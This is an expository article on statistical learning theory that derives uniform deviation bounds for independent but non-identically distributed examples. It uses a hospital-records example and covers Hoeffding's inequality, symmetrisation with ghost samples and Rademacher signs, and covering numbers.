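# Uniform convergence for independent examples with different distributions: symmetrisation, packing numbers and generalisation bounds

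## What does a uniform deviation bound promise when examples have different distributions?

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule that fits past data will also do well on other data. It usually assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same probability distribution and none carries information about the rest. In real data sets, the examples are often independent but not identically distributed. A uniform deviation bound guarantees that, with high probability, the average error on the sample is close to the expected error for every rule in a class simultaneously. Such bounds still hold when every example has its own distribution, but the expected error is then taken over the average of those distributions, which matters when interpreting the bound.

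### Examples, losses and the average distribution

Suppose three hospitals pool 10,000 patient records to predict which patients will return within thirty days of discharge. They agree in advance that hospital A will supply 5,000 records, hospital B 3,000 and hospital C 2,000. Each record is an example and contains the patient's measurements and outcome. A predictor is a function that takes the measurements and returns a yes or a no. A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that scores the prediction against the outcome; here it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Each predictor defines a function f that takes a whole record and returns the predictor's loss on it. The loss class F is the set of these functions for all the predictors under consideration.

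The examples are Z_1,…,Z_n, and P_i is the distribution of Z_i. Independence means that the contents of some records carry no information about the contents of others, which is plausible if every record belongs to a different patient and no outbreak links them. Identical distribution would require P_1 = P_2 = … = P_n, which is not plausible here because the hospitals treat different populations and may code their outcomes differently. The 10,000 examples have three distinct distributions between them, but the theory allows all n distributions to differ.

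Recent papers study the same structure using different terms. *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (2025) considers K clients on a network, each holding n independent examples from its own distribution, which is the hospital case with equal shares. In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), an algorithm collects M examples in each of t rounds, so n = Mt, and each round has its own distribution. The proof adapts a textbook argument to show that independence alone is enough for uniform convergence.

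Three definitions carry the rest of the subject. The empirical risk of f is its average on the sample,

R̂(f) = (f(Z_1) + … + f(Z_n)) / n.

The average distribution is the equal-weight mixture

P̄ = (P_1 + … + P_n) / n,

and the average risk P̄f is the expected value of f on an example from P̄. In the hospital case P̄ describes the following procedure: choose hospital A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 or C with probability 0.2, then take a random patient there. If a rule errs on 10% of patients at A, 20% at B and 30% at C, its average risk is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.17. Had A and C exchanged their shares of the data, the same rule would have an average risk of 0.23. So P̄ is partly a product of how people collected the sample, and no actual population of patients need look like it.

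What makes P̄ the right reference point is a one-line calculation. Writing P_i f for the expected value of f(Z_i),

E[R̂(f)] = (P_1 f + … + P_n f) / n = P̄f.

The empirical risk of a fixed function has expected value equal to its average risk, whatever the P_i are. This follows from the linearity of expectation alone, so it does not require independence. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) makes the corresponding point for mean estimation, where the average of the individual distributions replaces the common distribution once they are allowed to differ. In simple cases, the sample is also enough to estimate P̄ itself. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) shows that if an example can take at most k values, one draw from each of roughly k/ε² distributions suffices to estimate their average to within ε in total variation distance, the largest gap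 between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed function

Centring says nothing about how far R̂(f) typically strays from P̄f. Independence supplies that, through an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, let X_1,…,X_n be independent random variables, with X_i always between a_i and b_i, and let S be their sum. Then for every t > 0,

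P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(b_i − a_i)²).

For losses between 0 and 1, put X_i = f(Z_i) and t = nε. Each range has length at most 1, and the inequality becomes

P(|R̂(f) − P̄f| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the variables to be identically distributed, because its proof uses only their independence and their ranges. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that S − E[S] is at least t by e^(−st) times the expected value of exp(s(S − E[S])). Because the variables are independent, this expectation is a product of n factors, one for each variable. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the i-th factor by exp(s²(b_i − a_i)²/8), which depends only on the range of X_i. Multiplying these bounds and choosing s to minimise the result gives the upper-tail bound. The same argument for −S gives the lower-tail bound, and adding the two produces the factor 2 in the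 two-sided inequality. The lecture notes for UC San Diego's *MATH 281C* also state the one-sided result with separate constants a_i and b_i for each variable. Introductions to learning theory, such as von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), tend to state the inequality only for i.i.d. variables because that is the setting they study.

With 10,000 records and a 5% chance of failure, the inequality gives a deviation of √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. The rule with average risk 0.17 therefore makes roughly 1,560 to 1,840 mistakes on the pooled sample with probability at least 95%, provided we chose the rule before looking at the records.

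### Why the inequality fails for a function chosen from the data

A learning algorithm violates that proviso because it picks a function f̂ after looking at Z_1,…,Z_n. The losses f̂(Z_1),…,f̂(Z_n) all depend on the entire sample through the choice of f̂, so in general they are no longer independent, and the product step in the proof fails. The centring fails too, because an algorithm that selects for low empirical risk tends to choose functions whose losses on this sample happen to be lower than expected, so R̂(f̂) tends to lie below P̄f̂.

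The effect is large even when the rules are not fitted to the data. Suppose 1,000 rules each guess by tossing a fair coin, so each has a true error rate of one half, and all are tested on the same 100 records. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any single rule's observed error rate deviates from one half by 16 percentage points or more is at most about 1.2%. Yet the best of the 1,000 rules will typically make only about 34 mistakes, so its observed error rate will typically be about 16 points too low as an estimate of its future error rate.

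Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the extreme case. The input is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 from one half upwards. The classifier stores the training examples, returns the stored label for any training input, and returns +1 for every other input. Its empirical risk is exactly 0. Its true risk is one half, the same as for random guessing, because a new input almost never matches a stored one. The gap between the two risks therefore stays at one half for every n. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each fixed function that this classifier might turn out to be, but it does not apply to the function selected using the data.

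### A bound for all functions at once

The remedy is to control the worst case over the class. The uniform deviation is

Δ = sup over f in F of |R̂(f) − P̄f|,

where "sup" (supremum) can be read as "maximum" when F is finite. If Δ ≤ ε, then |R̂(f̂) − P̄f̂| ≤ ε for any f̂ in F, however the algorithm arrived at it. The guarantee needs no analysis of the algorithm at all, which is its great convenience and also the reason it can be pessimistic.

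For a finite class of m functions the proof is short. The event Δ ≥ ε occurs exactly when at least one of the m functions deviates by ε or more. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), and Hoeffding's inequality bounds each term, so

P(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ 2m exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

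Δ ≤ √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n).

With m = 1,000 candidate rules, n = 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, ln(40,000) is about 10.6, and dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a two-sided deviation bound of about 0.023. The figure for a single rule was 0.0136, so allowing a choice among a thousand rules less than doubles the bound. A million rules would give about 0.030. The bound depends on the number of rules only through the square root of a logarithm, while halving it takes four times as many records.

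A hospital can thus pick one of the 1,000 rules by any method, including intuition, and estimate the rule's average risk from its training error to within 0.023. The 5% refers to the draw of the 10,000 records, so all 1,000 statements hold together in at least 95% of such draws. The statements concern risk under P̄, so a rule's risk at hospital C alone may be well above its average risk.

A sharper bound holds when some function makes no mistakes on the sample. If the loss is 0 or 1, a fixed f gets every example right with probability (1 − P_1 f)(1 − P_2 f)…(1 − P_n f). A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so this product is at most (1 − P̄f)^n, which is at most exp(−nP̄f). By the union bound, the chance that any of the m functions has average risk above ε and still makes no mistakes is at most m exp(−nε). With the same numbers as before, a rule that makes no mistakes on the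 10,000 patients has average risk below 0.001, more than twenty times better than the general bound. Bernstein-type inequalities, which take the variance of the losses into account, interpolate between these two bounds. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) proves a uniform inequality of this type for independent examples with different distributions, again with P̄ as the reference.

### What this implies for the best-fitting rule

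The commonest way to choose f̂ is empirical risk minimisation: take the function in F with the smallest empirical risk. Let f* be the function in F with the smallest average risk, which nobody can identify without knowing the P_i. How much worse than f* can f̂ be? Split the difference into three parts:

P̄f̂ − P̄f* = [P̄f̂ − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f*)] + [R̂(f*) − P̄f*].

The first and third brackets are each at most Δ, because f̂ and f* both belong to F. The middle bracket is at most 0, because f̂ minimises the empirical risk. Hence

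P̄f̂ ≤ P̄f* + 2Δ.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give this derivation for i.i.d. data, but it holds unchanged when the examples have different distributions, because it is algebra about a single sample and uses no probability. In the hospital example, the rule with the fewest mistakes has an average risk within about 0.046 of the lowest among the thousand rules. If the algorithm finds only an approximate minimiser, with empirical risk up to η above the smallest, the right-hand side increases by η. The factor 2 is slightly larger than necessary, because f* does not depend on the sample and so Hoeffding's inequality for one function is enough to bound the third bracket.

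The comparison is with the best function in F, so it is of little use if every function in F is bad. Practitioners therefore tend towards larger classes, for which the union bound soon becomes uninformative. For example, the class of rules of the form "predict a return if the patient's creatinine level exceeds θ" contains one rule for every real number θ. Both m and the right-hand side 2m exp(−2nε²) are then infinite, so the inequality places no useful limit on the probability.

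A computer that stores θ in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 rules. For one threshold and 10,000 records, this count gives a deviation bound of about 0.049, which is reasonably small. But the bound rises to about 0.47 for a rule with 100 such parameters, and with 1,000 it exceeds 1 and tells us nothing. It also changes with the number format, which does not affect how well a rule predicts.

The union bound adds the probabilities of the bad events without accounting for their overlap. Two thresholds that differ in the third decimal place classify nearly every patient alike, so if the sample gives a poor estimate of one threshold's error rate, it almost certainly gives a poor estimate of the other's. Counting them separately makes the bound looser than necessary for finite classes and useless for infinite ones.

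### Early results on unequal distributions

By the 1970s, statisticians had obtained uniform results for an infinite class of functions without assuming identical distributions. For real-valued observations, the empirical distribution function at x is the share of observations that are at most x. This is the empirical risk of the function that equals 1 up to x and 0 beyond, so a statement about all x is a uniform statement about an infinite class. Van Zuylen (1976), in *Some Properties of the Empirical Distribution Function in the NON-i.i.d. Case*, compared the empirical distribution function with the average of the n individual distribution functions. For every ε > 0 there is a constant β between 0 and 1 such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the empirical function is at most 1/β times the average at every x. With the same probability, it is at least β times the average at every x from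 the smallest observation onwards.

The constant does not depend on the number of observations or on their distributions, provided the distributions are continuous. Van Zuylen wanted the result for proving that rank statistics are approximately normal. A bound on ratios is useful there because, far out in the lower tail, both functions are close to 0 and a bound on their difference gives almost no information. Van Zuijlen (1978), in *Properties of the Empirical Distribution Function for Independent Nonidentically Distributed Random Variables* (the same author, under another spelling), derived further properties without requiring continuity.

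Wellner (1981), in *A Glivenko-Cantelli theorem for empirical measures*, moved from distribution functions on the line to observations in a general metric space. The empirical measure puts weight 1/n on each observation, and the average measure P̄ changes as n grows. One of the two distances in the theorem is a uniform deviation over a class of smooth functions. It is the largest difference between the two measures' averages of f, over all functions f whose maximum size and steepness add up to at most 1. Wellner proved that this distance tends to 0 with probability one if the sequence of average measures is tight, meaning that for every ε > 0 a single compact set (on the real line, a closed bounded interval will do) carries at least 1 − ε of the mass of every average measure.

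The condition rules out mass that escapes to infinity, and Wellner gives an example of what can happen when mass does escape. Suppose the n-th observation is uniform on the interval from 2n − 2 to 2n − 1, so that the observations fall in disjoint intervals. After seeing the data, one can draw a gently sloping function that is 0 at every observation and rises in between. Its empirical average is 0, while its average under P̄ stays above a fixed positive constant. This is the same construction as the memorising classifier, but with smooth functions. Tightness is sufficient but not necessary. If the n-th observation is always the number n, the average measures are not tight, but they equal the empirical measures, so the deviation is zero.

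Distribution functions need no such condition. Wellner cites a theorem of Galen Shorack showing that the largest gap between the empirical and the averaged distribution function tends to 0 for independent real observations with any distributions. This covers the escaping intervals. A function that switches once from 1 to 0 cannot fit each new observation separately, as the smooth functions can. Restricting the class strongly enough can therefore remove the need for any condition on the P_i.

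## How do a ghost sample and random signs replace the unknown average risk?

The union bound counts each function separately, even when several give identical losses on the sample. For an infinite class, we would like to treat all functions that agree on the n examples as a single function, but these functions can have different average risks. For example, two creatinine thresholds may classify all 10,000 sampled patients alike and still differ in average risk, because they classify some unsampled patients differently. The deviation R̂(f) − P̄f therefore depends on the values of f at every possible record.

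Symmetrisation removes P̄f in two steps. It first replaces P̄f with the mean of f on a second, imaginary sample, so only the values of f at 2n points matter. It then multiplies the losses by random signs, which makes it possible to discard the imaginary sample. The second sample and the signs exist only in the proof, so a hospital that applies the bound doesn't need to collect more data or toss coins.

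### The expectation form

Let Z_1',…,Z_n' be a ghost sample. Its members are independent of one another and of the real sample, and Z_i' has the same distribution P_i as Z_i. In the hospital case the ghost sample consists of 10,000 imaginary records, each from the same hospital as the real record in its place. Write R̂'(f) for the mean of f on the ghost sample, and let σ_1,…,σ_n be Rademacher signs, independent of both samples. The Rademacher complexity of the class is

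Rad(F) = E sup_f |(1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i)|,

and the expectation form of symmetrisation is the inequality

E[Δ] ≤ 2 Rad(F).

The proof begins by writing the average risk as an expected mean. Let E' denote the expectation over the ghost sample with the real sample held fixed. The calculation that gave E[R̂(f)] = P̄f also gives E'[R̂'(f)] = P̄f, and R̂(f) does not involve the ghost sample, so

R̂(f) − P̄f = E'[R̂(f) − R̂'(f)].

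Next comes Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the convex function. Taking absolute values and then a supremum over f is a convex operation. For each f, the absolute value of the average above is at most the average of |R̂(f) − R̂'(f)|, which is at most the average of the largest such difference over the class. Hence Δ ≤ E' sup_f |R̂(f) − R̂'(f)|, and taking the expectation over the real sample gives

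E[Δ] ≤ E sup_f |(1/n) Σ (f(Z_i) − f(Z_i'))|.

The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown risk. But the ghost sample fluctuates too, so for a fixed f, the difference between the two means has twice the variance of R̂(f) − P̄f.

Now exchange Z_1 with Z_1'. The two are independent and have the same distribution, so the pair has the same joint distribution in either order, and the exchange does not affect the other pairs, which are independent of this one. The 2n points together therefore have the same joint distribution as before, and the expectation on the right-hand side keeps its value. But the exchange has turned f(Z_1) − f(Z_1') into its negative, and it has done so for every f at once, because it acts on the data and leaves the functions alone. The same holds for any set of pairs. For every fixed choice of signs s_1,…,s_n,

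E sup_f |(1/n) Σ (f(Z_i) − f(Z_i'))| = E sup_f |(1/n) Σ s_i (f(Z_i) − f(Z_i'))|.

All 2^n choices of signs give the same number, so their average is also that number. Averaging over all choices with equal weight is the same as inserting Rademacher signs. In the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the sign σ_i determines which point of the i-th pair belongs to which sample.

The last step splits the sum. By the triangle inequality,

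E sup_f |(1/n) Σ σ_i (f(Z_i) − f(Z_i'))| ≤ E sup_f |(1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i)| + E sup_f |(1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i')|.

The ghost sample has the same distribution as the real sample, so both terms on the right equal Rad(F). This proves the inequality.

The quantity Rad(F) measures how closely the losses in the class can match random signs. If F contains a single function, the signed terms mostly cancel and Rad(F) is at most 1/√n. Suppose instead that F can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample. Then for either sign, some f has loss 1 on exactly the examples with that sign. At least half the examples share a sign, so Rad(F) is at least 1/2. The bound on E[Δ] is then at least 1, which is uninformative because the losses lie between 0 and 1.

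### The one place where the distributions matter

The proof compares distributions only in the exchange step, which requires Z_i and Z_i' to have the same distribution. Z_i and Z_j can have different distributions when i ≠ j. In the hospital example, each exchange swaps a real patient with an imaginary patient from the same hospital, so it doesn't matter that hospital C's patients are unlike hospital A's. The same proof would work even if all 10,000 distributions were different.

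The exchange step requires each ghost example to have the same distribution as the real example it is paired with. If the ghost sample were instead drawn i.i.d. from the average distribution P̄, its expected mean would still be P̄f, so the first two steps would work, but the exchange would fail. A real record from hospital A and a ghost record from the pooled population have different distributions, so swapping them changes their joint distribution.

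The exchange step also requires independence, because swapping one example with its ghost must not affect the other pairs. Dependent data therefore need a different kind of ghost sample.

The appendix to *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* contains a version of this lemma for data collected in rounds, adapted from one that Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson had stated for i.i.d. data. The authors swap one index at a time and point out that only z_j and its ghost need to come from the same distribution D_j. Their inequality is one-sided and has no absolute values:

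E sup_f (P̄f − R̂(f)) ≤ 2 E sup_f (1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i).

This inequality has no absolute values, so both sides are 0 for a class with one function, while the expected absolute deviation is usually positive. The one-sided form limits how far training error can fall below average risk, which matters most to someone about to use a predictor. Swapping P̄f and R̂(f) in the argument gives the same bound in the other direction.

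The lemma is used to analyse ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. The goal is an algorithm that returns exactly the same weights when it runs twice on fresh data. Theorem A.2 supports this by showing that the gradient of the empirical objective is uniformly close to the gradient of the expected one. The theorem is stated for i.i.d. samples from one distribution D, although the replicability result that relies on it allows a sequence of distributions. Its proof seems to cover unequal distributions too, because after symmetrisation it bounds signed sums with the data held fixed and then applies McDiarmid's inequality, which requires independence but not identical distributions. Still, a reader who wants to cite the theorem for unequal distributions would have to restate it first.

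### The tail form

An expected value says nothing directly about the chance of an unusually bad sample. The tail form of symmetrisation deals with that chance. If nt² ≥ 2, then

P(Δ > t) ≤ 2 P(sup_f |R̂(f) − R̂'(f)| > t/2).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved this in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* for i.i.d. observations and classes of events, which correspond to functions with values 0 and 1. The proof also works when the distributions differ and the losses take any value between 0 and 1.

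Suppose the real sample is a bad one, so that Δ > t. Then at least one function in F deviates by more than t. Pick one and call it f̃. (The supremum itself need not be attained, so the proof cannot simply take the worst function.) If the ghost mean of f̃ happens to lie close to its average risk, with

|R̂'(f̃) − P̄f̃| < t/2,

then the two samples must disagree about f̃, because

|R̂(f̃) − R̂'(f̃)| ≥ |R̂(f̃) − P̄f̃| − |R̂'(f̃) − P̄f̃| > t − t/2 = t/2.

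We still have to show that the ghost mean is this close at least half the time. The function f̃ depends on the real data, and this kind of dependence stopped Hoeffding's inequality from applying to a learned predictor. It causes no problem here because the ghost sample is independent of the real one. Once the real sample is fixed, f̃ is a fixed function, and the ghost sample serves as fresh test data.

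Chebyshev's inequality is now enough. It bounds the probability that a random variable lies at least a distance a from its mean by its variance divided by a². Variances of independent variables add, and a variable between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4 whatever its distribution, so

Var(R̂'(f̃)) = (1/n²) Σ Var(f̃(Z_i')) ≤ (1/n²) · n/4 = 1/(4n),

where the variances are conditional on the real sample. With a = t/2,

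P(|R̂'(f̃) − P̄f̃| ≥ t/2) ≤ (4/t²) · 1/(4n) = 1/(nt²) ≤ 1/2.

The last inequality is where the condition nt² ≥ 2 comes in. So, given any bad real sample, the two samples differ by more than t/2 on some function with probability at least one half. Averaging over the real samples gives

P(sup_f |R̂(f) − R̂'(f)| > t/2) ≥ ½ P(Δ > t),

and doubling both sides completes the proof.

The condition is mild. With 10,000 records it allows any t from about 0.0142 upwards, which is close to the 0.0136 that Hoeffding's inequality gave for a single rule. For smaller t, the final theorem gives only a trivial bound. Nowak (2009) assumes the condition without loss of generality in *Lecture 19* for this reason, since the bound he is proving exceeds 1 whenever the condition fails.

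Random signs enter as before. Exchanging pairs does not change the joint distribution of the 2n points, so

P(sup_f |R̂(f) − R̂'(f)| > t/2) = P(sup_f |(1/n) Σ σ_i (f(Z_i) − f(Z_i'))| > t/2).

One can stop here and keep both samples, or one can go on and discard the ghosts. Nowak discards them. If the signed difference exceeds t/2 for some f, then the signed mean over the real sample or the signed mean over the ghost sample must exceed t/4 in absolute value. The two events are equally likely, and the union bound gives

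P(Δ > t) ≤ 4 P(sup_f |(1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i)| > t/4).

This step lowers the threshold from t/2 to t/4, which worsens the constants in the final theorem, but the right-hand side now involves only the n real examples.

### Exchanging pairs or permuting everything

Vapnik and Chervonenkis used permutations instead of random signs. After introducing the second sample, they combined the two samples into one list of 2n observations and averaged over all (2n)! permutations. This works for i.i.d. data because every ordering of the list has the same joint distribution, a symmetry the paper relies on explicitly. With the 2n observations fixed, the problem becomes one of counting. For an event that contains m of them, they state that the share of permutations in which its frequencies in the two halves differ by at least t/2 is at most 2 exp(−nt²/8). They omit the proof, which they call a "simple but long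 computation".

Exchanging pairs gives the same bound more quickly. With the 2n points held fixed, the terms σ_i(f(Z_i) − f(Z_i')) are independent, have mean 0 and lie between −1 and 1. Each range has length at most 2, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|(1/n) Σ σ_i (f(Z_i) − f(Z_i'))| ≥ t/2) ≤ 2 exp(−2(nt/2)² / 4n) = 2 exp(−nt²/8).

Using fewer rearrangements therefore doesn't weaken the exponent, and it removes the assumption that the examples are identically distributed. A sample of two shows that the permutation argument needs that assumption.

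Let P_1 always give 0 and P_2 always give 1, and let F contain only the function f(z) = z. Both the real sample and the ghost sample are always (0, 1). The empirical risk and the average risk are both 1/2, so the deviation is 0. Exchanging Z_1 with Z_1', or Z_2 with Z_2', swaps two equal values, so the difference between the two sample means is also 0 after every possible exchange.

Permuting the whole list 0, 1, 0, 1 gives six equally likely choices for the two positions that make up the first half. Two of these choices put both ones in the same half, so the two halves have means 1 and 0, which differ by 1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's argument equates the true probability of a difference above t/2 with its average over permutations. Here the true probability is 0, while the average is 1/3 for every t below 2. The equality fails because the permutations produce samples such as (1, 1) that these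 distributions can never generate.

The discrepancy shrinks in larger samples but does not vanish. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 examples always give 0 and the other 5,000 always give 1. The true deviation is still 0, and pairwise exchanges still leave no difference between the samples. Under a random permutation of all 20,000 points, however, the difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of about 0.007, the same as for two independent samples of 10,000 from the mixture P̄. Permuting the list discards which distribution each example came from, so it reintroduces the sampling error of a pooled population.

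In this example the permutations overstate the deviation, which would do no harm in an upper bound. But the example doesn't show that permuting is always safe. The 1971 proof has an equality at this step, and it doesn't show that an inequality in the right direction holds when the distributions differ. Exchanging pairs instead avoids the need for such an inequality.

### What it costs to drop the ghost sample

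The two-point example also shows where the expectation form can be loose. With both samples present, the signed sum is σ_1(0 − 0) + σ_2(1 − 1) = 0, so everything up to the split is exact. After the split, the real sample alone contributes

|(σ_1 · 0 + σ_2 · 1)/2| = 1/2,

whatever the signs. Hence Rad(F) = 1/2 and the bound on E[Δ] is 1, when the true value is 0. The loss at the second example is entirely predictable, and subtracting the ghost's loss cancels it. Once the ghost has gone, the random sign turns this predictable loss into noise.

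Centring the functions restores the cancellation. Subtract from each loss its own expected value and define

Rad°(F) = E sup_f |(1/n) Σ σ_i (f(Z_i) − P_i f)|.

In the example, Rad°(F) = 0. In general, the complexity of the centred functions determines the expected uniform deviation up to a constant factor:

½ Rad°(F) ≤ E[Δ] ≤ 2 Rad°(F).

The upper bound follows from the earlier proof if one subtracts P_i f from both f(Z_i) and f(Z_i') before splitting the sum. This leaves their difference unchanged, and P_i f is the mean of both terms because Z_i and Z_i' share the distribution P_i.

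The lower bound is the reverse inequality, and its proof runs the same steps backwards. Fix the signs s_1,…,s_n. Each centred loss f(Z_i) − P_i f is the expected value of f(Z_i) − f(Z_i') over the ghost, so Jensen's inequality gives

E sup_f |(1/n) Σ s_i (f(Z_i) − P_i f)| ≤ E sup_f |(1/n) Σ s_i (f(Z_i) − f(Z_i'))|.

Exchanging pairs removes the signs from the right-hand side without changing its value. The right-hand side is then the expected largest difference between the two sample means. Each mean's largest deviation from P̄f has expectation E[Δ], so the triangle inequality bounds the right-hand side by 2E[Δ]. Averaging the left-hand side over the signs gives Rad°(F) ≤ 2E[Δ].

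So if the centred complexity is large, the uniform deviation really is large in expectation, and no cleverer proof could remove more than a constant factor. The difficulty is that nobody knows the values P_i f, so applications usually work with the uncentred Rad(F). The two complexities differ by at most

E sup_f |(1/n) Σ σ_i P_i f|.

For identically distributed examples, this term is small because all the P_i f equal the same number between 0 and 1, which comes out of the sum, and the average of n random signs has expected size at most 1/√n. With different distributions, the term can stay large as n grows. Suppose the i-th example is always the number i, and F contains the indicator function of every set of whole numbers. The empirical risk then equals the average risk for every f, so Δ = 0 for every n. But F can realise every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, so Rad(F) is at least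 1/2. A Rademacher complexity that stays well above 0 as n grows is a sign of real overfitting for i.i.d. data, but with unequal distributions it may only mean that functions in the class have different expectations under the various P_i.

The factor 2 can also make the bound looser than necessary. In the earlier example, 1,000 rules toss fair coins on 100 records. If the coin tosses count as part of each record, the expected uniform deviation E[Δ] is about 0.17. The uncentred complexity is about 0.20, which gives a bound of 0.41, and the centred complexity Rad°(F) is about 0.17, which gives 0.34. Even the centred bound does not need the factor 2 here, because the losses already have the symmetry that the ghost sample is used to create. Each loss minus its expected value is +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability, so multiplying it by a random sign does not change its distribution, and E[Δ] equals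 Rad°(F) exactly.

*Improved Rademacher symmetrization through a Wasserstein based measure of asymmetry* (2016) builds on this observation by measuring how asymmetric the variables are and using that measure to tighten the inequality. For example, the improved inequality reduces the coefficient of E[Z] from 8 to 2 in a textbook bound on the variance of Z, the supremum of a sum of independent, centred variables. The textbook theorem assumes the variables are independent and bounded but does not require them to be identically distributed.

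### A version for convex functions

Nong and Ledent (2026), in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, state symmetrisation in a more general form. Their subject is contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar representations to inputs of the same class and dissimilar ones to inputs of different classes. The lemma appears in an appendix of classic results, and it allows each example its own distribution P_i from the start. For every convex, non-decreasing function φ,

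E[φ(Δ)] ≤ E[φ(2 sup_f |(1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i)|)].

The choice φ(x) = x gives back the expectation form. The proof follows the same route, except that Jensen's inequality has more to do. At the first step, φ must be non-decreasing and convex for the expectation over the ghost sample to move outside it. At the split, write A for the supremum of the signed mean over the real sample and B for the same quantity over the ghost sample. Convexity gives

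φ(A + B) ≤ ½ φ(2A) + ½ φ(2B),

and A and B have the same distribution, so the two halves add up to E[φ(2A)].

The extra generality is useful because φ can be an exponential. With φ(x) = exp(λx) for some λ > 0, Markov's inequality turns the lemma into a tail bound,

P(Δ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt) · E[exp(2λA)],

which needs no condition on nt². What the lemma cannot do is deliver the tail form itself. That would require φ to jump from 0 to 1 at t, and such a function isn't convex. This is why the tail form has a separate proof, with Chebyshev's inequality in place of Jensen's.

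Nong and Ledent take a different route from expectation to high probability. Replacing one example changes R̂(f) by at most 1/n for every f, so it changes Δ by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality says that a function of independent variables with this property exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). The authors apply it to the deviation in each direction. They apply it again to the complexity, in order to replace its expected value by the value for the sample at hand,

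R̂ad(F) = E_σ sup_f |(1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i)|,

where E_σ averages over the signs alone. For losses between 0 and 1, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ 2 R̂ad(F) + 3 √(ln(4/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.044. The first term contains no unknown distribution and depends on F only through the lists of losses (f(Z_1),…,f(Z_n)), so two creatinine thresholds that classify all 10,000 patients alike now count as one function.

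## How can an infinite class be treated as a finite one?

The complexity R̂ad(F) treats the sample as fixed, so only the Rademacher signs are random. Each function f becomes a vector of n numbers between 0 and 1,

(f(Z_1), …, f(Z_n)),

and the class becomes a set of points in n-dimensional space. Hur (2024), in *Empirical Processes*, gives this a geometric reading. Each choice of signs is one of 2^n diagonal directions, and the signed sum measures how far a vector extends in that direction. The complexity is the furthest extent of the set, averaged over the directions and divided by n.

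*A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* (2026), which derives a uniform law for independent examples with different distributions, notes that the complexity of the class on a given sample is the same quantity as in the i.i.d. case. The distributions P_i matter only when one averages this complexity over samples.

The set of loss vectors may still be infinite. For example, predictors that output probabilities and are scored by squared error can produce a continuum of loss vectors on a single record. But if every vector in the set is close to at least one of a few, we can bound the signed averages of those few and add a small term for the approximation error.

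### The largest of finitely many signed averages

Let V be a set of N vectors with n entries each, all between 0 and 1. Then

E_σ max over v in V of (1/n) Σ σ_i v_i ≤ √(2 ln N / n).

Learning theorists usually call this Massart's lemma, after the statistician Pascal Massart. The lecture notes *Rademacher Bounds and Rademacher Calculus* prove it with the exponential method behind Hoeffding's inequality. Let M be the largest of the N signed sums Σ σ_i v_i, and take any λ > 0. By Jensen's inequality, exp(λE[M]) is at most E[exp(λM)]. The exponential of the largest sum is at most the total of all N exponentials, and because the signs are independent, the expected value of each exponential is a product:

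E exp(λ Σ σ_i v_i) = Π ½(e^(λv_i) + e^(−λv_i)) ≤ Π exp(λ²v_i²/2) ≤ exp(nλ²/2).

The first inequality follows from comparing the power series of the two sides term by term, and the second uses v_i ≤ 1. Hence exp(λE[M]) ≤ N exp(nλ²/2), and taking logarithms gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + nλ/2.

With λ = √(2 ln N / n), the two terms are equal and sum to √(2n ln N). Dividing by n completes the proof.

The proof replaces the maximum with a sum, which serves as its union bound and ignores overlap in the same way. The vectors can be related in any way, because only the signs have to be independent. Adding the negative of every vector to V gives a bound on the largest absolute value, with 2N in place of N.

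*Uniform Inference for Kernel Density Estimators with Dyadic Data* (2022) states symmetrisation for independent, non-identically distributed variables in a form that lets us subtract any constant a_i from f(Z_i) before multiplying by the random sign. The constant must be the same for every f, and it cancels between the real loss and the ghost loss just as P_i f did. Setting a_i = 1/2 puts all entries between −1/2 and 1/2, which halves the lemma's bound. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 records, the bound on E[Δ] falls from 0.078 to 0.039.

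### Covers and packings

To say which vectors are close, we need a distance. The empirical L1 and L2 distances between two functions are

d_1(f, g) = (1/n) Σ |f(Z_i) − g(Z_i)|,

d_2(f, g) = √((1/n) Σ (f(Z_i) − g(Z_i))²).

For losses of 0 or 1, d_1 is the share of records on which two functions' losses differ, and d_2 is the square root of d_1. In general d_1 ≤ d_2, so functions that are close in d_2 are also close in d_1. Two functions that agree on the whole sample are at distance 0, even if they differ elsewhere.

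Fix one of these distances and a radius ε > 0. An ε-cover is a set of functions such that every f in F lies within ε of at least one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover made of functions in F. The packing number M(ε) is the largest number of functions in F that are pairwise more than ε apart. The two are nearly interchangeable:

M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

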